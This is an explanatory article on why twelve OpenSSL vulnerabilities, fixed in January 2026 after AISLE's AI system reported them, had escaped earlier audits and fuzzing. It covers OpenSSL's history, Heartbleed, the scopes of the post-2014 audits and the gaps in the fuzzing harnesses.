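# Why old flaws in OpenSSL escaped audits and fuzzing until AISLE's AI found them

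## OpenSSL and the twelve flaws fixed in January 2026

OpenSSL is an open-source encryption library. Programs that exchange data over the internet use it to open encrypted connections, check certificates, sign messages and read key files. On 27 January 2026 the project released fixes for twelve vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could exploit. The security company AISLE, which searches source code with an AI system, had reported all twelve, and some were more than 25 years old. Outside specialists had audited parts of the library, and fuzzers (programs that run software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for failures) had tested it for years, but neither had found these flaws.

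### What OpenSSL does and where it came from

OpenSSL is best known for implementing TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website whose address begins with https. TLS replaced an older protocol, SSL, which the library is still named after. In 2005 the project described its goal as a toolkit for both protocols and a general-purpose cryptography library. Most of the twelve flaws are in the cryptography library, which is less well known. The project also ships a command-line program, `openssl`, that administrators use to create keys and sign files.

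Web servers, mail programs and operating systems all use OpenSSL. According to OpenSSL's *Security Policy*, many sites run a copy that a vendor supplied, probably bundled with an operating system, so an update from that vendor protects them best. In *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, Stanislav Fort (2026) cited industry estimates that OpenSSL encrypts at least two-thirds of the world's internet traffic. Fort works at AISLE and named no source for the estimates, so the figure is rough.

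The oldest code in OpenSSL comes from a library called SSLeay. Eric A. Young, whose initials end the name, began it in 1995, according to Packt's *The history of OpenSSL*, and Tim Hudson joined him later. Mark Cox, one of OpenSSL's founders, recounted what followed in OpenSSL (2018) on the project's twentieth anniversary. In 1998 Young and Hudson worked for C2Net, which sold a secure web server built on open-source software. When they decided to leave for RSA, the maker of a commercial SSL toolkit, SSLeay's future became unclear. Cox and Ralf Engelschall, two developers of the Apache web server, discussed a successor that October. In December Engelschall copied the source code of SSLeay 0.8.1, 0.9.0b and the unreleased 0.9.1b into a new repository. The group cleaned up the files, added patches and published the result as OpenSSL 0.9.1c on 23 December 1998.

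OpenSSL began with several years of Young's code, including any mistakes it contained. Cox recalled that a small, changing group of people ran the project for the next fifteen years, mostly in their spare time.

### The formats and the memory errors

Seven of the twelve flaws are in code that reads key files, timestamps, or signed and encrypted messages. These all use ASN.1, a notation and encoding for structured data. Each item in ASN.1 data normally consists of a type label, a length and a value, and items can contain other items, as they do in a certificate.

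Three formats built on ASN.1 recur among the flaws: PKCS#7, CMS and PKCS#12. PKCS#7 and the newer CMS are formats for signed or encrypted messages, and secure email uses both. Tomáš Mráz, chief technology officer of the OpenSSL Foundation, explained in *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (2026) that the OpenSSL project still supports PKCS#7 but regards its functions as legacy and tells programmers to use CMS. A PKCS#12 file usually holds a private key with its certificate. Applications seldom accept such files from strangers, which lowers the severity rating of several flaws below.

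OpenSSL's developers write mostly in C, a language that leaves it to the programmer to use memory correctly. Three ways of getting this wrong come up repeatedly:

- An *out-of-bounds write* puts data outside the space that the program reserved for it and damages whatever lies there. The usual result is a crash. In bad cases an attacker can use the damage to run code of their own.
- A *NULL dereference* happens when a program follows a pointer that points to nothing. The program normally crashes on the spot. Security people call a crash that an attacker can cause a denial of service.
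- *Type confusion* means reading a stored value as though it were of a different type. OpenSSL keeps a general ASN.1 value as a type label plus a slot of memory whose meaning depends on the label. For a string, the slot holds the address of the string; for a true-or-false value, it holds the value itself. Code that assumes a string without looking at the label can end up using a tiny number as an address.

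### Severity ratings and CVEs

A CVE is the public identifier of an accepted vulnerability, such as CVE-2026-22796. OpenSSL's developers decide which reports deserve one and assign each a severity, which has four levels under the current policy. Critical flaws affect common configurations and are likely to be exploitable, for example to steal a server's private key remotely. High flaws pose less risk, perhaps because they affect less common configurations. Moderate flaws include those that only cause a denial of service, those in less common protocols and local flaws. Low flaws may affect only the command-line program, cause crashes only in clients or less common protocols, or need several unlikely conditions at once.

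These definitions and the way OpenSSL applies them have changed, so a Low rating from 2026 is not quite equivalent to one from 2015. OpenSSL (2015) introduced the top level in *New severity level, "Critical"* after finding that High covered too wide a range. Mráz (2026), in *Address some of the issues with the security policy*, recorded further adjustments to the levels on 17 June 2026, so the January ratings predate the current wording. In reviewing the policy's first year, OpenSSL (2015) gave crashes in PKCS#7 parsing as an example of a Moderate issue. The PKCS#7 crash of January 2026 was rated Low, partly because the developers now consider that interface outdated.

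OpenSSL's policy excludes some bugs from receiving a CVE: attacks that need physical access to the machine, faults in the processor, and bugs that only crash the command-line program. It also excludes cases where an application passes an attacker's data to a function that OpenSSL never meant to receive it. One of the twelve flaws is in the command-line program, but it leaves part of a file unprotected instead of causing a crash. Fort argued that even a Low severity rating is hard to get, because OpenSSL rejects most reports and quietly fixes most of the remaining bugs without a CVE. He has an interest in saying so, since a high bar makes his company's results look better, but OpenSSL's developers, not AISLE, decided which flaws met it.

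OpenSSL rated the most serious of the twelve flaws High, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA scored it 9.8 out of 10 on the widely used CVSS scale, which counts as critical, according to heise online's news report *OpenSSL*. OpenSSL does not use CVSS. Its developers object that the scale takes too little account of the many ways people use the library and of how likely a given configuration is to be vulnerable.

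### The twelve vulnerabilities

The table is based on Mráz's advisory and arranges the flaws by the oldest release branch he listed as vulnerable. A release branch is a line of versions that the developers maintain together, and the year is when it was first released.

| CVE | Component | Kind of error | Severity | Oldest affected branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68160 | Line-buffering output filter | Out-of-bounds write | Low | 1.0.2 (2015) |
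| CVE-2025-69421 | PKCS#12 decryption | NULL dereference | Low | 1.0.2 (2015) |
| CVE-2026-22796 | PKCS#7 signature verification | Type confusion | Low | 1.0.2 (2015) |
| CVE-2025-69418 | OCB encryption mode | Last bytes left unencrypted and unauthenticated | Low | 1.1.1 (2018) |
| CVE-2025-69419 | PKCS#12 names, text conversion | Out-of-bounds write of one byte | Low | 1.1.1 (2018) |
| CVE-2025-69420 | Timestamp verification | Type confusion | Low | 1.1.1 (2018) |
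| CVE-2026-22795 | PKCS#12 parsing | Type confusion | Low | 1.1.1 (2018) |
| CVE-2025-15467 | CMS encrypted messages | Out-of-bounds write | **High** | 3.0 (2021) |
| CVE-2025-15468 | QUIC, a newer transport protocol | NULL dereference | Low | 3.3 (2024); introduced in 3.2 |
| CVE-2025-66199 | TLS certificate compression | Excessive memory allocation | Low | 3.3 (2024) |
| CVE-2025-11187 | PKCS#12 integrity check | Out-of-bounds write; NULL or invalid pointer | **Moderate** | 3.4 (2024) |
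| CVE-2025-15469 | Command-line signing tool | Input silently cut off at 16 MB | Low | 3.5 (2025) |

AISLE's reports reached OpenSSL between 11 September 2025 and 8 January 2026. Hamza, a researcher at Metadust, also independently reported one of the flaws, CVE-2025-11187, on 14 October, about a month after AISLE's first report.

### How old the flaws are

The last column of the table gives only a minimum age for each flaw. OpenSSL's developers analysed only the releases they still support, the oldest of which is 1.0.2, which they maintain for customers who pay for premium support. A flaw in 1.0.2 could date from shortly before 2015 or from the first import of SSLeay, and finding out which requires checking the history of the source files.

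Fort wrote that three of the twelve bugs date from 1998 to 2000, but he identified only one, CVE-2026-22796, which he traced to SSLeay. In its announcement, AISLE mentioned "issues dating back to 1998" but did not list them. It marked only two flaws as reaching back to 1.0.2, and CVE-2025-69421 was not one of them. Based on the repository history, Fort's three are very likely the first three in the table.

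Beck (2026), in *Ensure ASN1 types are checked before use*, fixed the PKCS#7 flaw by adding a type check to the file pk7_doit.c. LibreSSL, a fork of OpenSSL that the OpenBSD project started in 2014, has its own copy of that file, Young's *pk7_doit.c*, which begins with a copyright notice in Eric Young's name for 1995–1998. The notice is consistent with Fort's statement that the flaw came from SSLeay, though it doesn't establish when each line was written.

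The flaw in PKCS#12 decryption is in code added a few months after OpenSSL's first release. Stephen Henson, another founder, added PKCS#12 support in stages, and on 29 March 1999 he noted in OpenSSL's commit log that most of the work was complete. The missing check may be newer than the surrounding code, but it probably predates LibreSSL's 2014 fork from OpenSSL, since OpenBSD's developers had to make the same repair to LibreSSL in January 2026.

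Richard Levitte wrote the line-buffering filter in 2000 to solve a problem with printed output on VMS, an operating system for larger computers. OpenSSL's *Commit graph* lists only two later changes to the file up to January 2015. One switched off some debugging code and the other reformatted the source, so it is unlikely that either introduced the error. The error's age overstates the exposure, though, because the developers did not decide to include the filter in every build until March 2016, according to a later part of the *Commit graph*. Even then, the library itself used the filter only on VMS.

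So the code behind these three flaws dates from 1998 or earlier, from 1999 and from 2000, which is the range Fort gave.

Four more flaws go back to 1.1.1, and Mráz listed 1.0.2 as unaffected by all of them. Other evidence suggests that one of them, the timestamp flaw CVE-2025-69420, is older. It affects the handling of two versions of a certificate attribute. According to OpenBSD's log, one of its developers fixed the handling of the older version in LibreSSL in 2014, four years before 1.1.1 came out. OpenSSL's copy must have had the same gap by then, so at least that part of the flaw is more than eleven years old. The Linux vendor SUSE also patched the timestamp flaw in an older package, along with the three flaws that go back to 1.0.2, in *Security update for openssl-1_0_0* (2026).

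The evidence on the age of CVE-2026-22795, the type confusion in PKCS#12 parsing, is mixed. OpenBSD says LibreSSL needed a fix for it too, which suggests that the two projects inherited it from common code. But SUSE did not include it among the four flaws fixed in the older package. The other two flaws in this group, in OCB mode and in text conversion, first reached users in a release after 1.0.2, no later than 2018.

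The remaining five are younger still. The QUIC flaw arrived in version 3.2, which added support for that protocol in 2023. The certificate-compression flaw affects 3.3 but not 3.0. CVE-2025-11187 involves a way of protecting PKCS#12 files that OpenSSL has supported only since 3.4. The signing tool began cutting off large files with version 3.5 in April 2025, and AISLE reported the error that December.

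"Decades-old" therefore describes three of the twelve flaws with good evidence, and at most five if the timestamp flaw and its PKCS#12 relative are much older than listed. People and fuzzers had between eight months and roughly a decade to find the others.

The High-severity flaw is among the younger ones, a little over four years old when OpenSSL fixed it. Mráz listed 1.1.1 and 1.0.2 as unaffected, and OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.4* gives 3.0.0, from September 2021, as the first vulnerable version. Some secondary accounts date the flaw to 1998, an easy mistake when announcements mention the worst flaw and the oldest flaws together without saying which is which. The three flaws that go back to SSLeay and the project's first two years are all rated Low.

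## Heartbleed and the audits that followed

Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) was a flaw in OpenSSL's TLS code that let anyone who could connect to a server read parts of its memory. It became public on 7 April 2014, and companies and governments then began paying for outside reviews of the library. The reviewers concentrated on TLS, certificates and newly written code. At least eight of the twelve flaws disclosed in January 2026 were present in a version they examined. With one possible exception, these flaws were in parts of the code that nobody had clearly asked the reviewers to read.

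### A length that nobody checked

The heartbeat extension of TLS lets a program check that the other end of a connection still responds. The program sends a message containing some data, and the other end returns the same data. A heartbeat message consists of a type (one byte), the length of the data (two bytes), the data itself and at least 16 bytes of padding. It travels inside a TLS record, which has its own length field.

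Suppose a client sends the word "hello". The message takes up 1 + 2 + 5 + 16 = 24 bytes, and the server returns the five letters. An attacker could send the same message but give the data's length as 65,535 bytes. The vulnerable code reserved room for a reply of that size and copied 65,535 bytes, starting at the "h". Only 21 belonged to the message. The other 65,514 came from the server's adjacent memory, which might include passwords or the server's private key.

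*Dealing with Code That Is Opaque to Static Analysis* (Miller, Kupsch and colleagues, 2016) describes the repair, which took a few lines. The new code adds the sizes of the type field, the length field and the padding to the stated length, and discards the message if the sum exceeds the length of the record. In the example, the sum is 65,554 and the record holds 24 bytes.

Robin Seggelmann, then a doctoral student in Germany, wrote the heartbeat code. Stephen Henson reviewed it and added it to OpenSSL at the end of 2011. Neither noticed the missing check. The code reached users with version 1.0.1 in March 2012, and the flaw remained in released versions for a little over two years.

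*How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) collects accounts of Heartbleed's discovery. Neel Mehta's team at Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014 while reviewing the source code. Three engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April, using a new extension of their fuzzing tool. Careful code review or a suitable fuzzer could therefore find the error.

### Why the tools of the time missed it

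Commercial static analysis tools check source code without running it, and many looked for reads beyond the end of a buffer. Miller and Kupsch's group ran such tools on the vulnerable source code, and none reported Heartbleed. To detect the error, a tool must determine that the length came from an untrusted source and was never checked. In OpenSSL, the data passed through many layers of indirection between the network and the copying instruction. GrammaTech, the maker of CodeSonar, found that these long paths and the many calls through function pointers had prevented its analysis from finding the bug.

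GrammaTech's tool could in principle trace data from the network connection onwards, but this was too slow for normal use. When the company switched the feature on for the right section of code, the tool found the flaw. Wheeler does not count that as a success, since a user would have had to know where to look. The makers of Coverity, another tool, later added a shortcut that treats byte-swapping code as a sign of outside data, because numbers from the network usually arrive with their bytes in the opposite order from a PC's.

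Wheeler found one exception, a free tool called CQual++. After the disclosure, someone at a government laboratory reported that the tool had detected Heartbleed where commercial tools had not, but described it as "a bit difficult to run and interpret".

Ordinary tests were also poorly suited to finding Heartbleed. Developers mostly test whether correct input gives the correct result, and a correct heartbeat message caused no trouble. Measuring coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, would not have helped either, because the error was a missing check. A German study of version 1.0.1g, the release that fixed Heartbleed, found that OpenSSL's test suite contained no tests written from an attacker's point of view.

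Fuzzers sent incorrect input, but most only watched for crashes, and reading too much memory seldom causes one. AddressSanitizer, a compiler feature released in 2012, makes a program stop when it reads out of bounds. Kupsch and Miller at first thought that OpenSSL's memory management would have hidden the error even from such tools. Wheeler and another researcher, Chris Rohlf, examined the code and concluded that it would not have, and Kupsch and Miller revised their paper. In 2015 Hanno Böck combined AddressSanitizer with the fuzzer AFL and rediscovered Heartbleed in six hours on modest hardware. AFL had become much easier to use since early 2014, so his result is better evidence of what fuzzing could do by 2015 than of neglect by OpenSSL's developers.

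### Money, code review and the forks

Only one person worked on OpenSSL full-time when Heartbleed became public. Most of the project's income came from contract work. Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL Software Foundation put donations at about $2,000 a year, according to Wikiwand, an online encyclopedia. Two team members recalled in Hudson (2016), *OpenSSL after HeartBleed*, that the project could not make plans and keep to them, and had become "ultra cautious" about any change. That caution may be one reason so much code from the 1990s stayed unchanged.

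The Linux Foundation responded to Heartbleed with the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for neglected open-source projects. Peters (2015), in *OpenSSL To Undergo Major Audit*, put the fund at $1.2 million and listed Amazon Web Services among its twelve initial backers. It paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit. By early 2016 the OpenSSL team had about a dozen members, mostly volunteers, according to The Register's *OpenSSL fixes bug, gets dissed by German gov* (2016).

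The Register also recalled that in June 2014, when the team had no regular code reviews, it had admitted that its source code was a mess and its documentation poor. Later that year the project began requiring a second team member to approve every change. Such a rule catches mistakes in new code but doesn't prompt anyone to review a file that nobody edits, and the PKCS#7 code from SSLeay had already been in the library for more than fifteen years.

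Under its September 2014 security policy, OpenSSL began keeping a consistent public record of vulnerabilities. In a review of the policy's first year, OpenSSL called the TLS server its "most precious" component. Of the four High-severity flaws that year, two let an attacker crash a server, one weakened the encryption of connections, and one let an attacker forge certificates.

Theo de Raadt, the founder of OpenBSD, launched LibreSSL, a smaller version of OpenSSL, within weeks of the disclosure. Its developers deleted large amounts of code, much of it for outdated operating systems, but they kept the PKCS#7, PKCS#12 and timestamp functions, so LibreSSL inherited some of the twelve flaws.

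BoringSSL, Google's fork, began before Heartbleed and for a different reason. Google maintained more than 70 patches to OpenSSL, and keeping them consistent across Android, Chrome and other products had become laborious, as Adam Langley explained in ImperialViolet's *BoringSSL* (2014). Langley started with an empty directory and went through OpenSSL function by function, tidying each one or leaving it out. The parts he left out included CMS, PKCS#7 and timestamping. According to ImperialViolet's *BoringSSL* (2015), OpenSSL had about 468,000 lines and BoringSSL about 200,000, including new features and tests. However, Langley copied the ASN.1 and certificate code almost unchanged because it was too large to rework at once. He also warned that most users should stay with OpenSSL, since Google could drop functions because it controlled the programs that called them.

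### What the auditors examined

OpenSSL itself could not drop so much, so the people who commissioned audits had to decide which parts mattered most. Germany's information security agency, the BSI, paid for the study of version 1.0.1g, *Quellcode-basierte Untersuchung von kryptographisch relevanten Aspekten der OpenSSL-Bibliothek*. Meyer zu Bergsten, Korthaus and colleagues (2015) counted roughly 570,000 lines in the whole project and first sorted its directories into relevant and irrelevant ones, keeping what TLS 1.2 needs, such as certificates, random numbers and the main ciphers.

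In March 2015, NCC Group (2015) announced an audit of the next major version of OpenSSL. Kenneth White's Open Crypto Audit Project organised it. The audit would focus primarily on the TLS code, and NCC Group warned that it "won't cover every single corner of the codebase". *The OpenSSL 1.1 Audit* (White, 2016) lists TLS, certificates and ASN.1 as high priorities, and S/MIME, the secure-email standard that uses PKCS#7 and CMS, as a lower one. The auditors relied mainly on automatic tools for the more complex ASN.1 parsing. They fuzzed two certificate-reading functions for 228 hours each, running each function more than 28 million times, and saw no crashes.

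The auditors found serious errors in the TLS code, including two buffer overflows that might have let an attacker run code. These were in a development version, and OpenSSL (2016) reported that the audit found nothing above Low severity in any released version. The project followed many of the recommendations. It wrote safer functions for building messages, broke up long functions and made the handling of sizes more consistent, mostly in the TLS library. It also made fuzzing a regular part of development.

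Quarkslab's *OpenSSL Security Assessment* (2019) covers four parts of version 1.1.1: TLS 1.3, the random number generator, the password protocol SRP and the interface to Windows' certificate store. The engineers surveyed past vulnerabilities but ignored those found before 2014, assuming that "source code older than five years widely differs from the current ...". That assumption was wrong for the code behind the three oldest flaws, although the audit's narrow scope would have excluded that code anyway.

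In 2023 four consultants from the security company Trail of Bits examined OpenSSL 3.1.2. *OpenSSL Security Assessment* (Ammann, Dahlgren and colleagues, 2024) states that they concentrated on providers, the modules through which version 3 supplies its algorithms, and on eight newly added cryptographic functions. OpenSSL (2024) described the audit more broadly as focused on libcrypto, the cryptography library, which could suggest that it covered most of the flawed components. The consultants judged the library "defensively implemented and well tested", and added that their findings were not a complete list of its defects.

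The security company 7ASecurity examined two additions before they became part of OpenSSL. Its *DEfO-2 OpenSSL HPKE PR Security Audit* (2023) covers HPKE, a method of public-key encryption, and its *Pentest Report* (2025) covers Encrypted Client Hello, a TLS extension that uses HPKE to hide which website a browser is contacting.

| Auditors | Sponsor | Date and effort | Code examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
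| Meyer zu Bergsten and colleagues | BSI | Report of November 2015; effort not stated | 1.0.1g, mainly what TLS 1.2 uses | Problems with random numbers and compiler settings |
| NCC Group | Core Infrastructure Initiative | 2015, in two phases; effort not stated | Development code for 1.1.0: TLS, certificates, ASN.1, input and output, arithmetic, main ciphers | Nothing above Low in released versions |
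| Quarkslab | Private Internet Access and DuckDuckGo, through the non-profit OSTIF | 2018, final report January 2019; 60 person-days | 1.1.1 before release: four components | Two ways to crash a client |
| Ammann and colleagues | Alpha-Omega, an open-source security fund, through OSTIF | 28 August to 22 September 2023; nine engineer-weeks | 3.1.2: providers, key encoders and decoders, new algorithms, HTTP client | 23 findings: 4 medium, 6 low, 13 informational |
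| 7ASecurity | Open Technology Fund | October 2023; effort not stated | Proposed HPKE code | No directly exploitable flaws |
| 7ASecurity | Not established | 2025; effort not stated | Proposed Encrypted Client Hello code | 5 vulnerabilities, 6 suggestions for hardening |

The effort was small for a library of this size. According to White's slides, OpenSSL had at least 412,000 lines of code in March 2015. Each Quarkslab engineer would have had to read nearly 7,000 lines a day to cover it all in 60 person-days.

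### Where the twelve flaws lay

The next table compares the flawed components with the scopes of the four larger audits. "Not listed" means the published scope description does not mention the component.

| Flawed component | BSI study (1.0.1g) | NCC Group (1.1.0 in development) | Quarkslab (1.1.1) | Trail of Bits (3.1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line-buffering filter | Out of scope | Uncertain | Out of scope | Not listed |
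| PKCS#7 signatures | Out of scope | Lower priority | Out of scope | Not listed |
| PKCS#12 decryption, parsing and text conversion | Out of scope | Not listed | Out of scope | Not listed |
| Timestamp verification | Out of scope | Not listed | Out of scope | Not listed |
| OCB encryption mode | Did not exist | Not listed | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| CMS encrypted messages | Flaw did not exist | Flaw did not exist | Flaw did not exist | Not listed |
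| QUIC, certificate compression, PKCS#12 integrity check, signing tool | Flaws did not exist | Flaws did not exist | Flaws did not exist | Flaws did not exist |

The clearest case is the BSI study, which rated the relevance of each directory in the cryptography library and marked PKCS#7, PKCS#12, CMS, timestamps and the input-output layer "Nein" (no). The three oldest flaws, and very probably the timestamp flaw, were already in those directories. The study marked the command-line tools "Eventuell" (possibly), but the faulty signing code dates from ten years after the study.

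The line-buffering filter is the only flawed component that auditors may have been told to read. It belongs to OpenSSL's input-output layer, called BIO, which NCC Group's auditors reviewed in 2015. White's slides limit that review to "composition & file functions" without naming files, so it is unclear whether anyone read the filter's code. Most builds did not yet include the filter, so auditors had little reason to choose it.

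Trail of Bits' audit came closest to the flaws by date, since eight of the twelve were present in the version it covered, 3.1.2. The consultants explicitly excluded OCB mode and most other variants of the AES cipher, and they also left out the function that derives keys from passwords for PKCS#12 files. CMS, which contained the High-severity flaw, is not listed among the parts they reviewed. They also did not have time to read all of EVP, the general interface through which code such as CMS uses ciphers.

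The last four flaws were introduced in version 3.2 or later, and 3.2 was released two months after the consultants finished. Of the audits in the first table, only the 2025 one was late enough to have found any of them. Its work packages cover Encrypted Client Hello and its integration into OpenSSL, but it is unclear whether the auditors also read the neighbouring code for QUIC or certificate compression.

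The sponsors had good reason for these choices, because a TLS server accepts data from anyone who connects to it, whereas PKCS#12 files seldom come from strangers. CMS is the exception among the neglected formats, because a mail program may well have to process an encrypted message from a stranger.

An audit with a wider scope might still have missed these flaws. NCC Group's auditors did examine the ASN.1 code, but the type confusions are in the functions that use a value after that code has decoded and correctly labelled it. Reading the ASN.1 directory alone would not have revealed them. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 1.1.1* also lists a flaw in the ASN.1 decoder itself, which mishandles the length of items larger than 2 gigabytes.

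## What fuzzing and static analysis could reach

An audit lasts a few weeks, but automated tools can check OpenSSL all year round. In their 2023 audit, Ammann and colleagues noted that the project regularly ran the static analysis tool Coverity and fuzzed its code continuously through OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for open-source software. Such tools can check far more code than a person can read. But each detects only certain kinds of error, and what a fuzzer finds also depends on what its users set it up to test.

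### How a fuzzer searches

OpenSSL's developers can use two fuzzers, libFuzzer and AFL. Both are coverage-guided, which means that they record which parts of the program each input executes and use that record to decide what to try next. The process has six parts:

1. **Harness.** A programmer writes a small program that takes a block of bytes and passes it to chosen functions of the library.
2. **Starting inputs.** The fuzzer begins with a collection of examples, called a corpus. For a certificate harness, these might be valid certificates.
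3. **Mutation.** The fuzzer picks an example and changes it. It may flip a few bits, delete or repeat a piece, or join parts of two examples.
4. **Coverage feedback.** The compiler has added instructions that record which branches of the code run. If a changed input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer adds that input to the corpus and later mutates it further.
5. **Sanitizers.** The compiler has also added checks, such as AddressSanitizer, that stop the program when it makes certain mistakes.
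6. **Oracle.** The fuzzer treats a crash or a sanitizer's stop as a failure, and usually also a run that takes too long or uses too much memory. It saves the input so that a developer can reproduce the problem.

Coverage feedback greatly reduces the number of tries a fuzzer needs. For example, a parser might accept only data that begins with four particular bytes, which it compares one at a time. Random data has a 1 in 256⁴ chance of passing, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps an input as soon as the first byte is right, because the program then runs new code to compare the second. Each byte takes about 256 tries on average, so roughly 1,000 changes are enough if each is made to the right byte.

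This advantage disappears when the program checks everything at once, as with a digital signature. An almost correct signature leads to the same branch as a completely wrong one, so the fuzzer gets no feedback that it is getting closer. It then needs a validly signed example to start from, and most changes to the signed data invalidate the signature.

### Four conditions for finding a flaw

A fuzzer can find a flaw only if all of these conditions hold:

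1. A harness calls the faulty code, directly or through other functions.
2. The fuzzer can produce the input and the program state that trigger the error. State includes whatever the program has set up beforehand, such as keys, passwords, options and earlier messages.
3. The build and the hardware contain the faulty path. Compilation options leave some code out, and some code runs only on particular processors.
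4. The failure is visible to the oracle.

Getting TLS code into the right state for fuzzing can take a lot of work. At the start of a connection, the client and server exchange random numbers, and later messages contain hashes that depend on them. An input saved from one fuzzing run would normally fail in the next because the numbers had changed. OpenSSL's fuzzing instructions say that the TLS client and server harnesses use predictable numbers to avoid this. The developers left the hash checks on and stored inputs that contain the correct hashes for those numbers.

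The instructions also enable features such as the RC5 cipher and the MD2 hash function so that fuzzers can reach them. For the TLS harnesses, the developers combine inputs from several builds, including a 32-bit version and one without assembly code. OpenSSL has hand-written assembly code for many processors, and a machine whose processor lacks the required instructions runs a different version of the function. A fuzzer on that machine can run for years without executing the assembly version.

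Sanitizers reveal many memory errors that would otherwise go unnoticed because they do no immediate damage, but they do not check whether a function's output is correct. One of the January 2026 flaws left the end of a message unencrypted. An encryption function can do this without making a memory error, in which case the fuzzer detects no failure.

### What OpenSSL's harnesses called

OpenSSL's developers keep their fuzzing harnesses in a directory named `fuzz`. An early version of the instructions, *I Can Haz Fuzz?*, came with seven harnesses: two for ASN.1, two for arithmetic with large numbers, and one each for CMS, configuration files and the TLS server. Version 3.6.0, which preceded the January 2026 fixes, had 30, according to Debian's file list. Nine of them cover TLS and the related protocols DTLS and QUIC, and none is named after PKCS#12 or timestamps.

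Ammann and colleagues found that OpenSSL's fuzzing harnesses mainly covered functions that receive untrusted input. They advised the project to write more harnesses, including some for functions that programmers could easily misuse. The file history in libreCMC's copy of OpenSSL credits Ammann with a harness for the provider modules.

OSS-Fuzz runs harnesses like these on Google's computers. Google (2021) described it as a way to share with open-source projects the methods that had uncovered thousands of bugs in its Chrome browser. The Core Infrastructure Initiative, the fund set up after Heartbleed, helped create it. In the eight years to November 2024, OSS-Fuzz helped developers fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. There is little doubt that fuzzing works when a harness reaches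 the code that contains the flaw.

Four harnesses matter most for the message and key-file formats among the twelve flaws:

| Harness | First copyright year | What it does with the input | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASN.1 | 2016 | Decodes, prints and re-encodes it as various structures, including PKCS#7 and PKCS#12 | Verifying, decrypting, or extracting keys |
| CMS | 2016 | Decodes and re-encodes a message | Decrypting the message or verifying its signatures |
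| S/MIME | 2023 | Reads a PKCS#7 message and looks up details of its signers | Verifying the signatures |
| PKCS#12 | 2026 | Decodes a file, checks its integrity and extracts its keys and certificates | Any password other than a missing or empty one |

OpenSSL's CMS harness, *cms.c* (2016), copies the fuzzer's bytes into memory and uses the library to decode them as a CMS message. If decoding succeeds, it re-encodes the message, discards the output and frees the memory. It never calls the functions that decrypt a message or verify a signature, and it supplies no key. The harness still makes the same calls in a 2026 copy of OpenSSL's source. It therefore did not fuzz CMS decryption, where the High-severity flaw was.

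OpenSSL's *smime.c* (2023) goes a little further with PKCS#7. After reading a message, it looks up each signer's certificate details and retrieves the encryption methods the signer claims to support. But it stops before verification, so it cannot reach an error that occurs only while OpenSSL checks a signature.

A fuzzing harness did use the PKCS#12 format before 2026. The ASN.1 harness that OpenSSL (2016) published interprets the same input as 29 different data types, including three from PKCS#12 and eleven from PKCS#7. For each type, it decodes the data, prints the result to a null output and encodes it again. This tests the decoder thoroughly, but it doesn't call the functions that applications use to open a PKCS#12 file, which check the password, decrypt the contents and interpret them. According to a comment in the 2016 file, the programmer also wanted to include timestamp responses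 but left them out because the type was hidden.

OpenSSL (2026) filled this gap with a dedicated PKCS#12 harness. It calls `PKCS12_verify_mac`, which checks the file's integrity, and `PKCS12_parse`, which extracts the private key and certificates. It calls each function twice, once with no password and once with an empty one. Version 3.6.0 does not include this harness, so this was very probably the first one in the source tree to call these functions.

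The developers had an earlier reason to write a PKCS#12 fuzzing harness. CVE-2024-0727 was a NULL dereference in `PKCS12_parse` and several related functions. The format allows certain fields to be empty, but OpenSSL did not check for that, so an attacker could crash an application with a malformed file. A fuzzer detects such a crash at once, yet the dedicated harness arrived two years later. The idea was not unusual, since Mozilla has a similar harness for its own cryptography library that decodes the file, then verifies it and validates its contents.

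The Linux kernel has its own PKCS#7 parser, which ordinary kernel fuzzers have difficulty reaching. Graham (2026), in *crypto*, wrote a harness that calls the parser directly, planted two artificial bugs in the code under test and ran a fuzzer, which found them within seconds. Planted bugs may be easier to trigger than ones that have survived for years, so the result is better evidence of the value of a harness that reaches the code than of how long a real search would take.

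### The certificate flaw of 2022

In November 2022, OpenSSL fixed a flaw that its fuzzers had missed even though one harness was devoted to certificates. CVE-2022-3602 was an out-of-bounds write in the decoder for Punycode, which represents international domain names in ASCII. OpenSSL used the decoder when checking email addresses against name constraints, rules that limit the names for which a certificate authority may issue certificates.

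The decoder stored each character as a four-byte number in a fixed-size buffer. Before adding one, it checked whether the number of characters already written was *greater* than the buffer's capacity. If a 16-character buffer was full, the decoder wrote a seventeenth character past the end, because 16 is not greater than 16. In the patch, which AlmaLinux also distributed, the developers replaced "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Pauli (2022), who committed the fix, noted that the error could cause a crash and possibly let an attacker run code.

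The flaw was recent. According to Rapid7, it affected only versions 3.0.0 to 3.0.6, so it had been in released versions for about fourteen months. OpenSSL first announced it as Critical, then lowered the rating to High. An attacker needed a malicious intermediate certificate that led back to an authority the victim trusted, because OpenSSL checked name constraints only after building such a chain.

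*Why CVE-2022-3602 was not detected by fuzz testing* (2022), a blog post by the researcher astarasikov, traces the calls that lead to the Punycode decoder. An application calls `X509_verify_cert`, which calls `verify_chain`, which checks the name constraints and eventually decodes the Punycode. The certificate harness read certificates but never called `X509_verify_cert`. The researcher ran it on the inputs stored with OpenSSL and measured no coverage of `x509_vfy.c`, the file that contains the verification code.

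A member of Google's open-source security team then pointed out that another harness did reach the file. OSS-Fuzz's coverage report of 31 October 2022 recorded about 4,600 executions of `verify_chain`, most likely through the TLS server harness. These runs ended before the name check because the fuzzer had not supplied a certificate chain that OpenSSL would accept. The researcher changed the certificate harness to use a self-signed certificate. It then ran most of `verify_chain` but still did not reach the name check, which required another well-formed certificate.

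A coverage report could therefore mark the function as reached even though the fuzzer never ran the dangerous part. Even with full coverage, a fuzzer could have run the faulty line many times without triggering the error, which appeared only when the buffer was exactly full.

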